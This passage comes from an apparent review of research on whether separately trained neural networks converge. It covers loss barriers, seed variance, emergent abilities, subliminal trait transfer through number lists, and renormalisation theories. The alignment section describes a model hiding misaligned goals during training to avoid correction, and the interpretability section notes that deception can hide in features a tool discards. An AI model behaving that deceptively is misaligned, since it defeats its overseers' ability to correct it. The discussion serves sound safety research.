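In the one-weight example, both endpoints have zero loss and the midpoint, w = 0, has a loss of 1, so the barrier is 1. If the barrier is zero, averaging the two networks in any proportion does no worse than the average of their losses. Because a difference in the order of the neurons can create a barrier, Kwok and colleagues also measured the barrier after reordering one network's neurons to match the other's. Their fourth measure compared representations near the end of the network.

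At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a large barrier. The same changes produced much smaller barriers when made just 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large changes, about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, produced any barrier. Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers, and networks with higher barriers also had less similar representations. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies had learned different functions, though they cannot rule out that a better alignment method would lower the barriers. The real networks also only partly resembled the one-weight example, because the distance between them did not grow exponentially.

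In one case, the barriers between models closely matched differences in their behaviour. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues about the 100 BERT models from McCoy's experiment. Sorting the models by the barriers between them gave essentially the same two groups as sorting them by accuracy on the word-overlap sentences. The models that used grammar lay in one low-loss region, and those that matched words lay in another.

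Training is usually much more stable when it starts from a pretrained network. In the butterfly experiments, pretrained networks could tolerate changes orders of magnitude larger than networks with random weights could. But more pretraining did not always help. On some language tasks, the BERT models with the longest pretraining had the largest barriers after fine-tuning, and the language model OLMo could also become less stable with longer pretraining.

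### Abilities that appear in some runs only

Sometimes the runs fall into two groups, with almost none in between. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds for each network size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some runs learned a method that carried over to the longer numbers and others failed.

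Averaging over seeds hides differences between networks. Suppose 40 of 100 seeds give networks that score 100% and the other 60 give networks that score zero. The mean is 40%, a score that no network has. If 60 seeds succeed with larger networks, the mean rises to 60%, which looks like steady progress. But someone who trains one network of each size has a 36% chance of seeing the score jump from zero to 100%, and a 16% chance of seeing it fall from 100% to zero. Zhao and colleagues argue that many sudden "emergent" abilities arise this way, because a gradual change in the probability of success looks abrupt to anyone who trains a single network per size.

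Training hundreds of large models from scratch would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it by taking a pretrained Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, replacing its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, and training it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times. When the questions made up 10% of the data, the runs split into two groups. One stayed near zero accuracy because it never learned the answer format, while the other scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. The split remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so it was not caused by scoring answers as simply right or wrong. The distribution of ordinary training loss across the same runs had a single smooth peak.

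Chance also affects when an ability appears. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed the PolyPythias models through training. Some abilities appeared suddenly and at random points, when the model learned the attention patterns they required.

### Subliminal learning

Weights may also hold information that only a closely related network can use. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model is instructed to love cats and then writes lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes everything except the numbers. The student starts as a copy of the teacher, without the instruction, and trains on 10,000 of these lists. It may then name the cat as its favourite animal, although the lists never mention cats.

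A short calculation suggests why a common starting point could matter. Let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + δ, where δ is a small gradient step towards some trait, and let the student start at θ₀. The student trains on any input x to match the teacher's output. If g is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about g·δ, and one step of gradient descent on the squared error changes the student's weights by

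η (g·δ) g

The component of this change along δ is proportional to (g·δ)², which is never negative. To a first approximation, training on any input therefore moves the student towards the trait or leaves it where it was. This does not hold for a student that starts from different weights, because its gradient has no particular relation to δ and a step may move it in either direction.

If training always produced the same weights, apart from harmless reordering and rescaling, then a trait that one network can pick up from lists of numbers should also transfer to other networks once their weights are suitably aligned. Transfer that depends on the networks having started from the same weights is therefore evidence against universality at the level of weights. It is much weaker evidence about features, since two networks can store the same feature in different weights.

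The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained low-rank adapters (LoRA), which limit the change in each weight matrix to a set number of independent directions, called the rank. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Removing the model's standard opening instruction at test time reduced the rank-32 result to 12.9%. The calculation guarantees only that the student does not move away from the trait, so a weak or absent effect does not contradict it. But these results make subliminal learning a poor basis for any broad claim about how trained networks differ.

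### Path dependence and alignment

Alignment researchers, including Evan Hubinger and Vivek Hebbar, discuss these questions in terms of path dependence, which is how much the final network depends on the chance details of its training run. If path dependence is low, one can hope to predict the result from general tendencies of training, such as a preference for simple functions, and a careful study of one run will be a good guide to the next. If it is high, the order in which a network learns things can determine the final network's properties.

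The main worry concerns a model that behaves well throughout training, either because it has the goals its developers intended or because it has other goals and is trying to avoid correction. Both explanations fit all the training data, as shape and colour did in the earlier example. If path dependence is low, nearly all runs would produce the same kind of model, and developers would need to work out which kind. If path dependence is high, the outcome might depend on whether the model acquired the intended goals before it understood that it was in training. Ten good runs would then be weak evidence about an eleventh, but developers would have more opportunity to change the outcome by intervening early.

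Path dependence can vary between properties and between stages of training. In the butterfly experiments, most of the sensitivity appeared in the first moments of training from random weights. McCoy's results show that fine-tuning can still affect which of two rules a network learns long after that.

### Whether more scale and data remove the differences

Researchers who expect convergence can accept most of this and reply that the differences will shrink as models and datasets grow. In the shape-and-colour model, if the training data also includes an example in which shape is 1, colour is −1 and the right answer is 1, only the weights (1, 0) fit all the data. Every run then ends at those weights, whatever its initial weights. A larger and more varied dataset should contain more examples of this kind.

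Average scores in larger models are steady. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten language models of 7 billion weights that differed only in their initial weights. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, the models averaged 70.1% with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, they averaged 11.9% with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, or about three problems. For most tests, the variation between seeds was well below the uncertainty from the limited number of questions. Changing the seed usually changes the data order too, but all ten runs used the same order, so the experiment doesn't measure that effect.

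Van der Wal and colleagues found that the smaller PolyPythias models went through similar phases of learning at similar times. Agreement between seeds on individual answers peaked at a κ of about 0.7 early in training, perhaps because all the models were giving the same wrong default answers, and then fell to a moderate level. Gender bias scores varied a good deal from seed to seed, which the researchers attribute to the tests' poor reliability.

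Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from five of the ten seeds at each size. The models' predictions first became more similar as they all learned how common each word is. The predictions then diverged as the models began to use context, even though all of them were getting better at prediction. After about 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps, the larger models' predictions slowly became more similar again. The smallest models' predictions did not, and ended about as different from each other as they had been with random weights.

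This supports the convergence side's claim about size, but only for part of the language. Predictions of common words and function words such as "the" and "of" became more similar across seeds during training, while predictions of rare words became less similar. Fehlauer and colleagues' largest model had only 410 million weights, and much larger models might differ somewhat less on rare words. But some words and situations will still be rare in any dataset, however large.

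Zhao and colleagues also found that larger models could either remove or create a split between runs. When they repeated the multiple-choice experiment with a Qwen model of 1.5 billion weights, the failing group disappeared, and all 80 runs scored around or above the level of guessing. In another experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. Networks with three layers applied neither rule consistently and mostly scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different answers. With six layers, most runs followed the grammatical rule perfectly, but some followed the word-order rule and scored zero. Adding more sentences whose structure pointed to the grammatical rule made runs more likely to learn it, but some runs still learned the word-order rule even when all such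 sentences pointed to the grammatical one.

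## The view that renormalisation explains why details do not matter

A third group of researchers, many of them physicists, hopes to calculate which differences between training set-ups matter. Renormalisation identifies which details matter in magnets and fluids by separating those whose effects grow under repeated coarse-graining from those whose effects fade. If something similar worked for neural networks, researchers could tell without retraining a network whether a change in width, loss or learning rate would affect what it learns.

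### Layers as coarse-graining

The first well-known version of the idea compared a network's layers to the steps of renormalisation. An image classifier's early layers respond to edges and its later layers to larger and more abstract patterns, much as repeated coarse-graining replaces atoms with larger and larger blocks. Mehta and Schwab's *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (2014) expressed this resemblance as an equation for one kind of network. The review *Machine Learning for Quantum Matter* (2020) calls their paper very influential, but also notes an earlier one that had turned a renormalisation scheme from quantum physics into a learning algorithm.

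Mehta and Schwab's network is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines. Each machine has a layer of visible units v, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units h. An energy function E(v, h) gives low energy to likely combinations of v and h, and training adjusts the connections until the visible units follow roughly the same distribution as the data. The hidden units of one machine then serve as data for the next.

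On the physics side is a scheme due to Leo Kadanoff. It starts from a magnet whose atomic moments, or spins, point up or down, with an energy function H(v). It adds a smaller set of new spins h, couples them to the old ones through an adjustable function T(v, h), and sums over every state of the old spins. This leaves an energy function for the new spins alone. Mehta and Schwab showed that if one sets

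T(v, h) = −E(v, h) + H(v)

then the new spins have exactly the same energy function as the hidden units of the Boltzmann machine.

Their simplest example is a chain of spins in which a coupling of strength J tends to align neighbours. Summing over every second spin leaves a chain half as long with a new strength J′, where tanh J′ = tanh² J. Starting from J = 1, the strength falls to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01 in four steps, so the chain approaches a fixed point at J = 0, where the spins are independent. One can draw a layered network that does the same, with each layer keeping half of the spins in the layer below.

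In a second example, they trained a network on simulated magnets, each a 40 × 40 grid of spins slightly above the critical temperature. The layers had 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units. After training, each hidden unit depended mainly on one compact patch of the grid, and the patches grew from layer to layer, as Kadanoff's blocks do. The architecture did not encode which spins were neighbours. A penalty on the connections pushed each unit to use only a few spins, but it did not favour spins that were close together.

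This result has little bearing on robustness. The equation holds for any choice of energy function, so it cannot distinguish networks that learn useful features from those that do not. Mehta and Schwab also warned that physicists usually apply renormalisation to systems with many symmetries, which ordinary data lack. Finally, the comparison concerns the layers of a single network, whereas robustness concerns what two separately trained networks have in common.

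### From layers to learned functions

Howard, Jefferson, Maiti and Ringel (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, applied renormalisation to a problem closer to that question. They considered the distribution of functions that training many networks on the same task would produce, and removed the parts of those functions that the networks had too little data to learn. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, extended the method to study which details of training have effects that grow or fade.

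In the 2025 set-up, training combines gradient descent with random noise and weight decay, and it continues until the distribution of the weights stops changing. Each run then produces a random function f(x). Physicists call a random function of position a field, and here the input x corresponds to position. Runs of the same set-up are draws from one distribution over functions, so the spread of that distribution measures how much runs differ.

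The calculation starts from the limit of very wide layers, in which a network's outputs on any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, so f is a Gaussian process. Both papers start from the lazy regime, in which the network's features also stay fixed during training. The relevant property of the untrained networks is then their kernel K(x, x′), the covariance between their outputs at two inputs. It is large if networks that give a high output at x also tend to give a high output at x′.

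Any function the network can learn is a sum of the kernel's eigenmodes, which are patterns over the inputs that are uncorrelated with each other across the data. For inputs on a line, they typically look like waves, with the slowest first. The eigenvalue λ_k measures how much untrained networks vary along mode k. For many real datasets, the eigenvalues roughly follow a power law,

λ_k ∝ k^(−1−α)

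where α depends on the data and the architecture.

Let f_k be the amount of mode k in the network's function and y_k the amount in the target. With P training examples, the log-probability of f_k after training is, up to a constant,

−f_k²/(2λ_k) − P(f_k − y_k)²/(2κ)

The first term favours functions that are common among untrained networks, and the second favours a close fit. The ridge parameter κ sets the balance between them, and a larger κ gives a looser fit. Setting the derivative to zero gives the average result of training:

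f_k = y_k × λ_k/(λ_k + κ/P)

The fraction is close to 1 when λ_k is much larger than κ/P and close to 0 when it is much smaller. It is one half at the threshold mode

k_P = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α))

Take α = 1, κ = 1 and λ_k = k^(−2). The threshold is mode 10 with 100 examples and mode 100 with 10,000.

| Mode | Eigenvalue | Share learned, P = 100 | Share learned, P = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99% | 99.99% |
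| 10 | 0.01 | 50% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.01% | 1% |

The same formula describes the differences between runs. If a network learns a share s of some mode, the variance between trained networks along that mode is 1 − s times the variance between untrained ones. With 100 examples, trained networks agree closely on mode 1, but their variance along mode 100 is still 99% of that between untrained networks. Fehlauer and colleagues saw a loosely similar pattern in language models, whose predictions converged across seeds for common words but not for rare ones, although those models are far from the setting this calculation covers.

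### Unlearned modes act as noise

So far the modes have been independent, so removing one does not change the others. With a finite sample they are not quite independent, because two patterns that are uncorrelated over all possible inputs can be correlated on a particular 100 of them. A pattern the network cannot learn therefore acts as noise in the patterns it can learn.

Jefferson and colleagues remove the unlearnable modes in thin slices, starting with the smallest eigenvalues. If the modes' values across the data are roughly Gaussian, removing a slice has only one effect, which is to add its eigenvalues to the ridge:

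κ_eff = κ + (sum of the removed eigenvalues)

This is a simple form of universality. The network's behaviour on the learnable modes depends on the removed modes only through a single number, so removing ten modes with eigenvalues of 0.01 has the same effect as removing a hundred with eigenvalues of 0.001. When the modes depend on each other in more complicated ways, the ridge can vary from one input to another, and more details of the removed modes affect the network's behaviour.

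The added ridge also affects how quickly the network learns. Suppose again that λ_k = k^(−2), but with no ridge to begin with. The eigenvalues beyond mode 10 add up to about 0.095, so the network half learns mode 10 when 0.01 = 0.095/P, or at about 10 examples. It half learns mode 100 at about 100 examples. The number of learned modes grows in proportion to the number of examples, whereas with a fixed ridge it grew only as the square root. Jefferson and colleagues offer this as a heuristic argument, since it uses their approximation at the edge of its range, but it reproduces a power law for the loss that other researchers had derived by different means.

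Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, treat the problem fully for simpler models. Their formulas for training and test error become exact as the numbers of dimensions and examples grow together. They cover ridge regression, which fits a linear function while penalising large weights, and random-feature models, which pass the inputs through fixed random features and train only the weights applied to them. In ridge regression, the effective ridge solves

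κ_eff = κ + Σ_k λ_k × (share of mode k not learned)

where the shares themselves depend on κ_eff. Modes far beyond the threshold contribute their whole eigenvalue, as in Jefferson and colleagues' sum, and partly learned modes contribute part of it.

Atanasov and colleagues write the result as κ_eff = Sκ. They obtain S from the S-transform, a tool from random matrix theory for products of random matrices. The same quantity measures overfitting, because the test error is S² times the training error. For example, take a regression with 50 equally important inputs, each with an eigenvalue of 1, and κ = 10:

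| Examples | Effective ridge | Test error ÷ training error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 41.1 | 17 |
| 100 | 17.4 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 1.1 |

With few training examples, the renormalisation is strong and training error is a very poor guide to test error. With many examples, the effective ridge returns to its original value and the gap between the two errors nearly closes. Atanasov and colleagues explain double descent in the same way. In double descent, test error can rise as a model approaches the size at which it just fits its training data, then fall as the model grows further.

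In the derivation, the data's covariance matrices behave like those of Gaussian data when there are many dimensions and many examples, so other details of the distribution drop out. In the relevant formulas, one can also replace the covariance of a particular training sample with an expression that depends only on the whole population, so two large samples from the same source should lead to nearly the same error.

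The random features do not always average out so well. Atanasov and colleagues found conditions in which randomness in the features limits performance even when there are more features than training examples, so the choice of seed still matters in models of that size. These results all concern models whose output is linear in the trained weights, so they do not cover networks that learn new features.

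### Which details grow under renormalisation

Jefferson and colleagues removed modes but did not rescale what was left, so they could not sort details into relevant and irrelevant ones. Peraza Coppola and colleagues add the missing step. If Λ is the highest mode, they first remove the modes between Λ/ℓ and Λ, for some factor ℓ greater than 1. They then multiply the remaining mode numbers by ℓ, so that the highest is Λ again, and rescale the outputs so that the term containing the eigenvalues keeps its form. As a result, P/κ turns into

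(P/κ) × ℓ^(1+α)

They stop at the threshold mode, where ℓ has reached ℓ_P = Λ/k_P, because the data largely determine the modes below it.

Suppose the highest mode in the earlier example is 1,000. With 100 examples, the threshold is mode 10, so ℓ_P is 100 and P/κ grows from 100 to 100 × 100², or one million. With 10,000 examples, the threshold is mode 100, so ℓ_P is 10 and P/κ grows from 10,000 to 10,000 × 10², also one million. After renormalisation the two descriptions are the same. Apart from a change of scale, a network trained on 100 examples looks the same around mode 10 as one trained on 10,000 examples does around mode 100. This self-similarity produces the power laws that the theory predicts for the loss.

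Real networks have finite width, and developers use various loss functions and learning rates. Peraza Coppola and colleagues represent such departures from the Gaussian limit by adding a term of the form

P U [Σ_k (f_k − y_k)²]²

Physicists would call this an interaction of strength U, because it makes the modes affect each other. It can arise from finite width or from adding a fourth-power penalty to the usual squared error. The researchers expect many other details to produce the same leading term with a different U, since this often happens in physics. If they are right, a single number summarises much of the difference between two training set-ups.

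In an ordinary physical theory, rescaling multiplies an interaction by ℓ raised to a definite power, called its scaling dimension, and the interaction is relevant if the power is positive. For networks, a single power is not enough to describe whether the interaction U grows or fades. Interactions in physics usually happen at a point in space, which imposes a rule on how waves of different lengths combine. The network interaction has no such rule and instead pairs each mode with itself, because it contains sums of squares.

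Peraza Coppola and colleagues let the two members of a pair differ by up to about one mode so that they can treat the mode number as continuous. Multiplying the mode numbers by ℓ widens this window to ℓ. A network's average error varies smoothly from one mode to the next, so the wider window includes about ℓ times as much of it. Random fluctuations in the error are independent from mode to mode, so they contribute only where the two members are the same mode, and widening the window does not increase their contribution. The part of the interaction that involves these fluctuations therefore grows more slowly, by one factor of ℓ.

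The researchers call the resulting range of powers a scaling interval. For this interaction, it runs from γ_U − 1 to γ_U. An interaction is strictly relevant if its whole interval is positive and strictly irrelevant if its whole interval is negative. A similar interaction built from three sums of squares would have an interval two units wide. In the simplest case they treat, the target follows y_k² ∝ k^(−2−α), and γ_U equals 2(1 + α). With α = 1, the interval runs from 3 to 4, so the interaction is strictly relevant.

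### Why more data would make networks alike

U grows, whereas skewness in repeated summing disappears because it shrinks at every step. This seems to count against universality. But more data leave fewer modes unlearnable, so the procedure stops sooner and U has fewer steps in which to grow.

The paper's criterion for the size of the effect is

U × ℓ_P^(γ_U − 1)

which is Uℓ_P³ in the example. Let one network have U = 10⁻⁷ and another U = 3 × 10⁻⁷. With 100 examples, ℓ_P is 100 and the effects are 0.1 and 0.3. With 10,000 examples, ℓ_P is 10 and they are 0.0001 and 0.0003, a thousand times smaller. Both networks are now almost exactly Gaussian processes, and they have the same kernel, so they are almost exactly alike. Peraza Coppola and colleagues compare this to asymptotic freedom, the property of some theories in particle physics that interactions weaken at high energies.

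The factor of a thousand probably overstates how fast this happens, because the criterion leaves out the P that multiplies U in the interaction. With P included, the interaction weakens a hundredfold at the upper end of the scaling interval and only tenfold at the lower end. The paper's formulas for the loss also imply that the leading correction falls tenfold relative to the Gaussian result.

The argument also applies less to changes that alter the kernel. Two networks whose kernel eigenvalues fall at different rates approach different Gaussian processes, and their losses can follow different power laws however much data they have. The exponent α is roughly analogous to the number of spatial dimensions in a magnet. Since architecture can affect α, the theory gives no general reason to expect all architectures to behave alike.

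The theory also reproduces only part of what physicists mean by universality. The fixed point that makes networks alike is the Gaussian process itself. Many real magnets are described by a fixed point with interactions, which has no ordinary counterpart in the theory because the equations for how U and P/κ change contain ℓ explicitly.

### Tests, and moving between datasets of different sizes

Peraza Coppola and colleagues tested the theory on a linear network, f = w·x, with the fourth-power term added. They generated artificial data with α = 0.2 and a target following y_k² ∝ k^(−1−β), with β = 0.3, and set U to 0.05. They ran each simulation for 50 million steps to measure the average error and the variance in every mode.

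The renormalised theory matched both quantities well, and did better than both the Gaussian theory without U and the standard method of treating U as a small correction. The remaining discrepancies were concentrated near the threshold between learnable and unlearnable modes, where fluctuations matter most. The researchers used real images only to check the theory's assumptions. With CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they confirmed that eigenvalues can follow a power law and that products of modes overlap roughly as the theory assumes.

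The central claim, that networks with different U converge as the data grow, has weaker support. Peraza Coppola and colleagues plot the loss their theory predicts for U = 0 and U = 0.05. The two curves approach the same power law, but the plot does not test whether trained networks do. Convergence can also be very slow. By their formulas, when α = 0.2 the leading correction shrinks relative to the Gaussian loss as P^(−1/6), so making it ten times smaller takes a million times more data. They also warn that departures from the Gaussian result may be significant for any realistic dataset.

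A second experiment concerned hyperparameter transfer, the practice of choosing settings such as the learning rate on a small system and adapting them to a large one. If renormalisation describes training, then systems of different sizes can lie on the same path, and one can follow the path from the settings of one to those of the other. The researchers simulated three systems:

| System | Examples | Settings | Result |
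|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | κ ≈ 3.98, U = 0.05 | Reference |
| 2 | 500 | Same as system 1 | Larger errors |
| 3 | 500 | Calculated from system 1 by renormalisation | Errors match system 1 on the modes they share |

Part of this adjustment only compensates for the change in the number of examples, P. The theory contains P only in the combinations P/κ and PU, so halving P while halving κ to about 1.99 and doubling U to 0.1 leaves both unchanged. Renormalisation adds a correction for the 500 modes that the smaller system lacks. The researchers call this an artificial form of transfer. It also went from more data to less, while developers usually want to go from a small network to a larger one, a case the researchers leave for later work.

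The calculation holds only when the ridge is large and U is small, so the network stays close to the Gaussian limit and its features change little. The theory averages over possible datasets in a way that ignores how one training sample differs from another, so it gives the same value for training and test error and misses the overfitting that Atanasov and colleagues calculate. It also excludes path dependence by assumption, because training continues until the distribution of weights settles and the starting weights have no lasting effect. A distribution close to a Gaussian also could not describe runs that split into two groups, as those of Zhao and colleagues did.

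### A programme for safety guarantees

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for using renormalisation to make AI systems easier to check. Interpretability is the study of how networks compute their outputs, and one of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a learned list. According to Greenspan and colleagues, such tools give no rigorous account of what they leave out. A researcher who finds no sign of deception in a model's thousand most important features could still miss deception in what the tool discarded.

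They want a guarantee of roughly this form: given a simplified description of the network, disturbances confined to the parts that the description leaves out can change a chosen measurement X by at most ε. They call this property separation of scales. Suppose that a measurement is

X = 3u + 0.01v

where u is a feature in the simplified description and v is one that it omits. If v always lies between −5 and 5, leaving it out changes X by at most 0.05. If v is usually that small but an unusual prompt can push it to 1,000, the error can reach 10. A bound that covers ordinary prompts is therefore no protection against a determined attacker. Greenspan and colleagues would ideally like a strict bound on everything left out, but they think a probabilistic one is a more reasonable first aim.

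The calculations of network outputs described above do not provide such a guarantee, because they concern average errors, which a rare but dangerous output barely affects.

Greenspan and colleagues distinguish two tasks. The first is to study implicit renormalisation, the way networks themselves organise information by scale. Their clearest example is the diffusion model, where the noise level acts as the scale, since heavy noise leaves only the overall composition of an image and lighter noise reveals textures and edges. Language models have several candidate scales, such as context length or the size of a kernel eigenvalue, and it is unclear whether any one of them is right. The second is to build tools that simplify a trained network in a way that respects its own scales. They see a rough version of this in sparse autoencoders, where a general "scientist" feature can split into separate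 features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer when the list of features is larger.

A method of this kind would take a set of features, a scale with a cutoff, and a measurement with an acceptable error. It would return a smaller set of features, a ranking of their relevance, and a bound on the effect of the discarded features. Greenspan and colleagues propose to develop such a method by building a toy model of renormalisation, probably involving networks trained on artificial data whose hierarchy the researchers know in advance. They also propose to build a general tool, comparable to a sparse autoencoder, that would extract features at several scales from real models. Both were still plans in February 2026.

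The groundwork they could report by then included the calculation by Peraza Coppola and colleagues, a proposed way to identify features using a kernel, code for generating hierarchical artificial data, and a candidate scale for language based on how models split text into tokens. Some members of the group had also written a paper, not yet published, on sparse autoencoders that learn hierarchies of features. None of this work sets a bound on how a working language model behaves.

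The agenda treats universality as a possible bonus. If it held within a family of models, small changes to the data, the initial weights or the architecture should have little effect on the important features and their ranking. A safety finding about one model would then have a good chance of applying to others in the family. Greenspan and colleagues see no fundamental reason why networks must have the fixed points that universality would require. They suggest testing whether small changes in training alter the simplified description gradually or abruptly.

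They also list ways in which the method could fail. It could use the wrong scale, set the cutoff in the wrong place, or rank features by a kind of relevance that does not suit the task. A subtler danger comes from physics, where some parameters shrink under renormalisation and yet cannot safely be set to zero. A simple model of a magnet gives a magnetisation m the energy

t m² + u m⁴

Below the critical temperature t is negative, and the energy is lowest at m² = −t/(2u). With t = −1, this gives m² = 5 when u is 0.1 and 50 when u is 0.01. The smaller u becomes, the more m² depends on it, and at u = 0 the energy has no minimum. Physicists call such a parameter dangerously irrelevant. If a network contained a feature of this kind, a tool that discarded small features would remove one that strongly affects the model's behaviour.

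## The view that the physics is only an analogy

Physics may be a useful source of ideas about neural networks without explaining why separately trained networks resemble each other. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, treat the label "renormalisation" as a matter of semantics and ask instead whether thinking about fixed points can teach us anything concrete about learning. Even Greenspan and colleagues, who support the physics, do not claim that modern networks are renormalisable in the physicist's strict sense. They expect the comparison to remain an analogy, though a rich one.

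### What a universality explanation needs

A universality explanation in physics has a scale (such as distance), a coarse-graining step, a fixed point and a list of relevant parameters. It also makes predictions that could turn out false, such as the value of a critical exponent.

Lin and colleagues give a toy example that has most of these parts. They suppose that the probability of an image depends on an energy, summed over the picture, of the form

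y₀φ² + y₁(∇φ)² + y₂(∇²φ)² + …

where φ is the brightness at a point, ∇φ is how fast it changes from place to place, and later terms capture finer variation. Averaging each b × b block of pixels and rescaling the result keeps this form but multiplies yᵢ by b^(2−2i). With b = 2, one step multiplies y₀ by 4, leaves y₁ alone and divides y₂ by 4. After three steps y₂ is 64 times smaller, so two collections of images that differed only in y₂ have become very hard to tell apart.

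That example is about images. The versions that concern networks themselves are less complete:

| Requirement | Mehta and Schwab: layers | Peraza Coppola and colleagues: kernel eigenmodes |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Depth in the network | Position in the list of eigenvalues |
| Coarse-graining step | Sum over the units of one layer | Average over the modes with the smallest eigenvalues |
| Fixed point | Known for a chain of spins, not for ordinary data | Gaussian process |
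| Relevant parameters | No list for ordinary data | Data relative to the ridge, and the interaction strength U |
| Predictions that could fail | Each unit depends on a compact patch, and patches grow with depth | Power laws for the loss, and matching errors across dataset sizes |

Diffusion models have a clearer scale than either, namely the noise level. But Greenspan and colleagues point out that adding and removing noise is a trained and roughly reversible process, whereas renormalisation in physics follows a system in equilibrium as the scale changes. The end point also reveals nothing about the images or the network, because enough noise turns any collection of images into the same Gaussian static.

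### Which scale, and in which direction?

Researchers have not agreed on which candidate scale suits a language model. Greenspan and colleagues rule out width, learning rate and dataset size because these set the conditions under which a network learns and do not order its parts from fine to coarse. Rescaling is also a problem because in physics it amounts to a change of units, but a network's quantities have no units. Nobody yet knows what principle should take the place of units.

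Supporters of the approach also disagree about which direction through a network counts as coarse-graining. A classifier seems to coarse-grain from input to output, since a photograph enters as thousands of pixel values and leaves as a single label. But one can also describe the layers as refining their input by picking out increasingly specific structure. Refinement could also happen over training, since a network starts with a crude description of the data and gains detail as it learns.

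The choice of direction matters because reversing it swaps relevant and irrelevant parameters. In repeated summing, each step multiplies the skewness by 0.71, so skewness is irrelevant. Running the steps backwards multiplies it by 1.41 each time, which would make it relevant.

There is a good argument that depth removes information during a single pass through a trained network. Each layer is a function of the one before, and Lin and colleagues cite a standard theorem that applying a function to data cannot add information about what produced the data. But losing information is not enough for renormalisation, since a network that outputs zero for every input also loses all information about it.

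Supporters can reply that physicists have no single correct scheme either. In a chain of spins, for example, one can keep every second spin or every third. With a coupling of J = 1, neighbouring spins have a correlation of 0.76. Keeping every second spin gives the new neighbours a correlation of 0.76², or 0.58, and keeping every third gives 0.76³, or 0.44. Both schemes still give the same correlations for the original chain. For spins that started six places apart, the first gives 0.58³ and the second 0.44², and both are about 0.2.

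The choice is harmless because of this agreement, which not every scheme achieves. Greenspan and colleagues mention that deleting spins from a two-dimensional grid leaves an exact description full of long-range interactions, and that removing those interactions by hand spoils the predictions. The reply therefore answers the demand for one true scale for networks, but supporters still need to show that different schemes agree about something measurable. Greenspan and colleagues suggest that some schemes may lead to similar descriptions of a network, but this is still a conjecture.

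### Interactions without distance

Renormalisation is much easier when each part of a system affects only its neighbours and the same rules apply everywhere. Lin and colleagues illustrate how much these two properties simplify a problem, using the example of 1,000 air-pressure readings from a microphone. A quadratic energy function for these readings has 501,501 coefficients. If only neighbouring readings interact, a few thousand remain, and if the rule is also the same at every moment, there are three. One then has only a few numbers to track at each coarse-graining step. Without such restrictions, each step can create new interactions until the simplified description is as complicated as the original.

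Neural networks often lack both properties. Attention lets a word draw on text thousands of words away. Neurons in an ordinary layer have no natural order, so there is no obvious distance between them. Kernel eigenmodes do have an order, but mode 1 and mode 100 are not interchangeable the way two places in a magnet are. The lack of ordinary locality is also why Peraza Coppola and colleagues needed scaling intervals instead of single powers.

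Long-range interactions do not rule out renormalisation. Physicists apply it to magnets with long-range forces, but in that case they know how the force weakens with distance. For networks, Greenspan and colleagues list several possible measures of distance, including the number of tokens between two words, links in a graph of language, and similarity under a kernel. They warn that a poor choice could produce descriptions that are cryptic and highly non-local.

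Even with a good scale and a good notion of distance, the best-understood fixed point would not explain similarities that arise through training. That fixed point is the Gaussian process limit in the lazy regime, where features stay fixed during training. Two networks near it have similar features because their initial weights come from the same distribution. This cannot explain why separately trained image classifiers both learn curve detectors, or why two language models both learn to refuse the same request.

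### What the layer mapping preserves

Mehta and Schwab's mapping between Boltzmann machines and Kadanoff's scheme led to a more technical dispute. Lin and Tegmark argued that the mapping was invalid, because a coarse-graining step can preserve a system's free energy without preserving the probabilities of its original states. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the sum of the weights e^(−H) over all states.

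A single spin whose up and down states each have weight 1 has a total weight of 2. If coupling it to new spins multiplies the up weight by 1.5 and the down weight by 0.5, the total is still 2 and the free energy is unchanged, but the spin now points up 75% of the time instead of 50%.

Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, replied that they agreed and had never claimed otherwise. An exact version of their scheme has to meet a stronger condition,

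Σ_h e^(T(v,h)) = 1 for every v

where v stands for the original spins, h for the new ones and T for the coupling between them. In the single-spin example the sums are 1.5 and 0.5, so the condition rules it out. It rules out Lin and Tegmark's counterexample for the same reason. Schwab and Mehta added that a misprint in their 2014 paper, which made the condition look equivalent to preserving the free energy, may have contributed to the misunderstanding.

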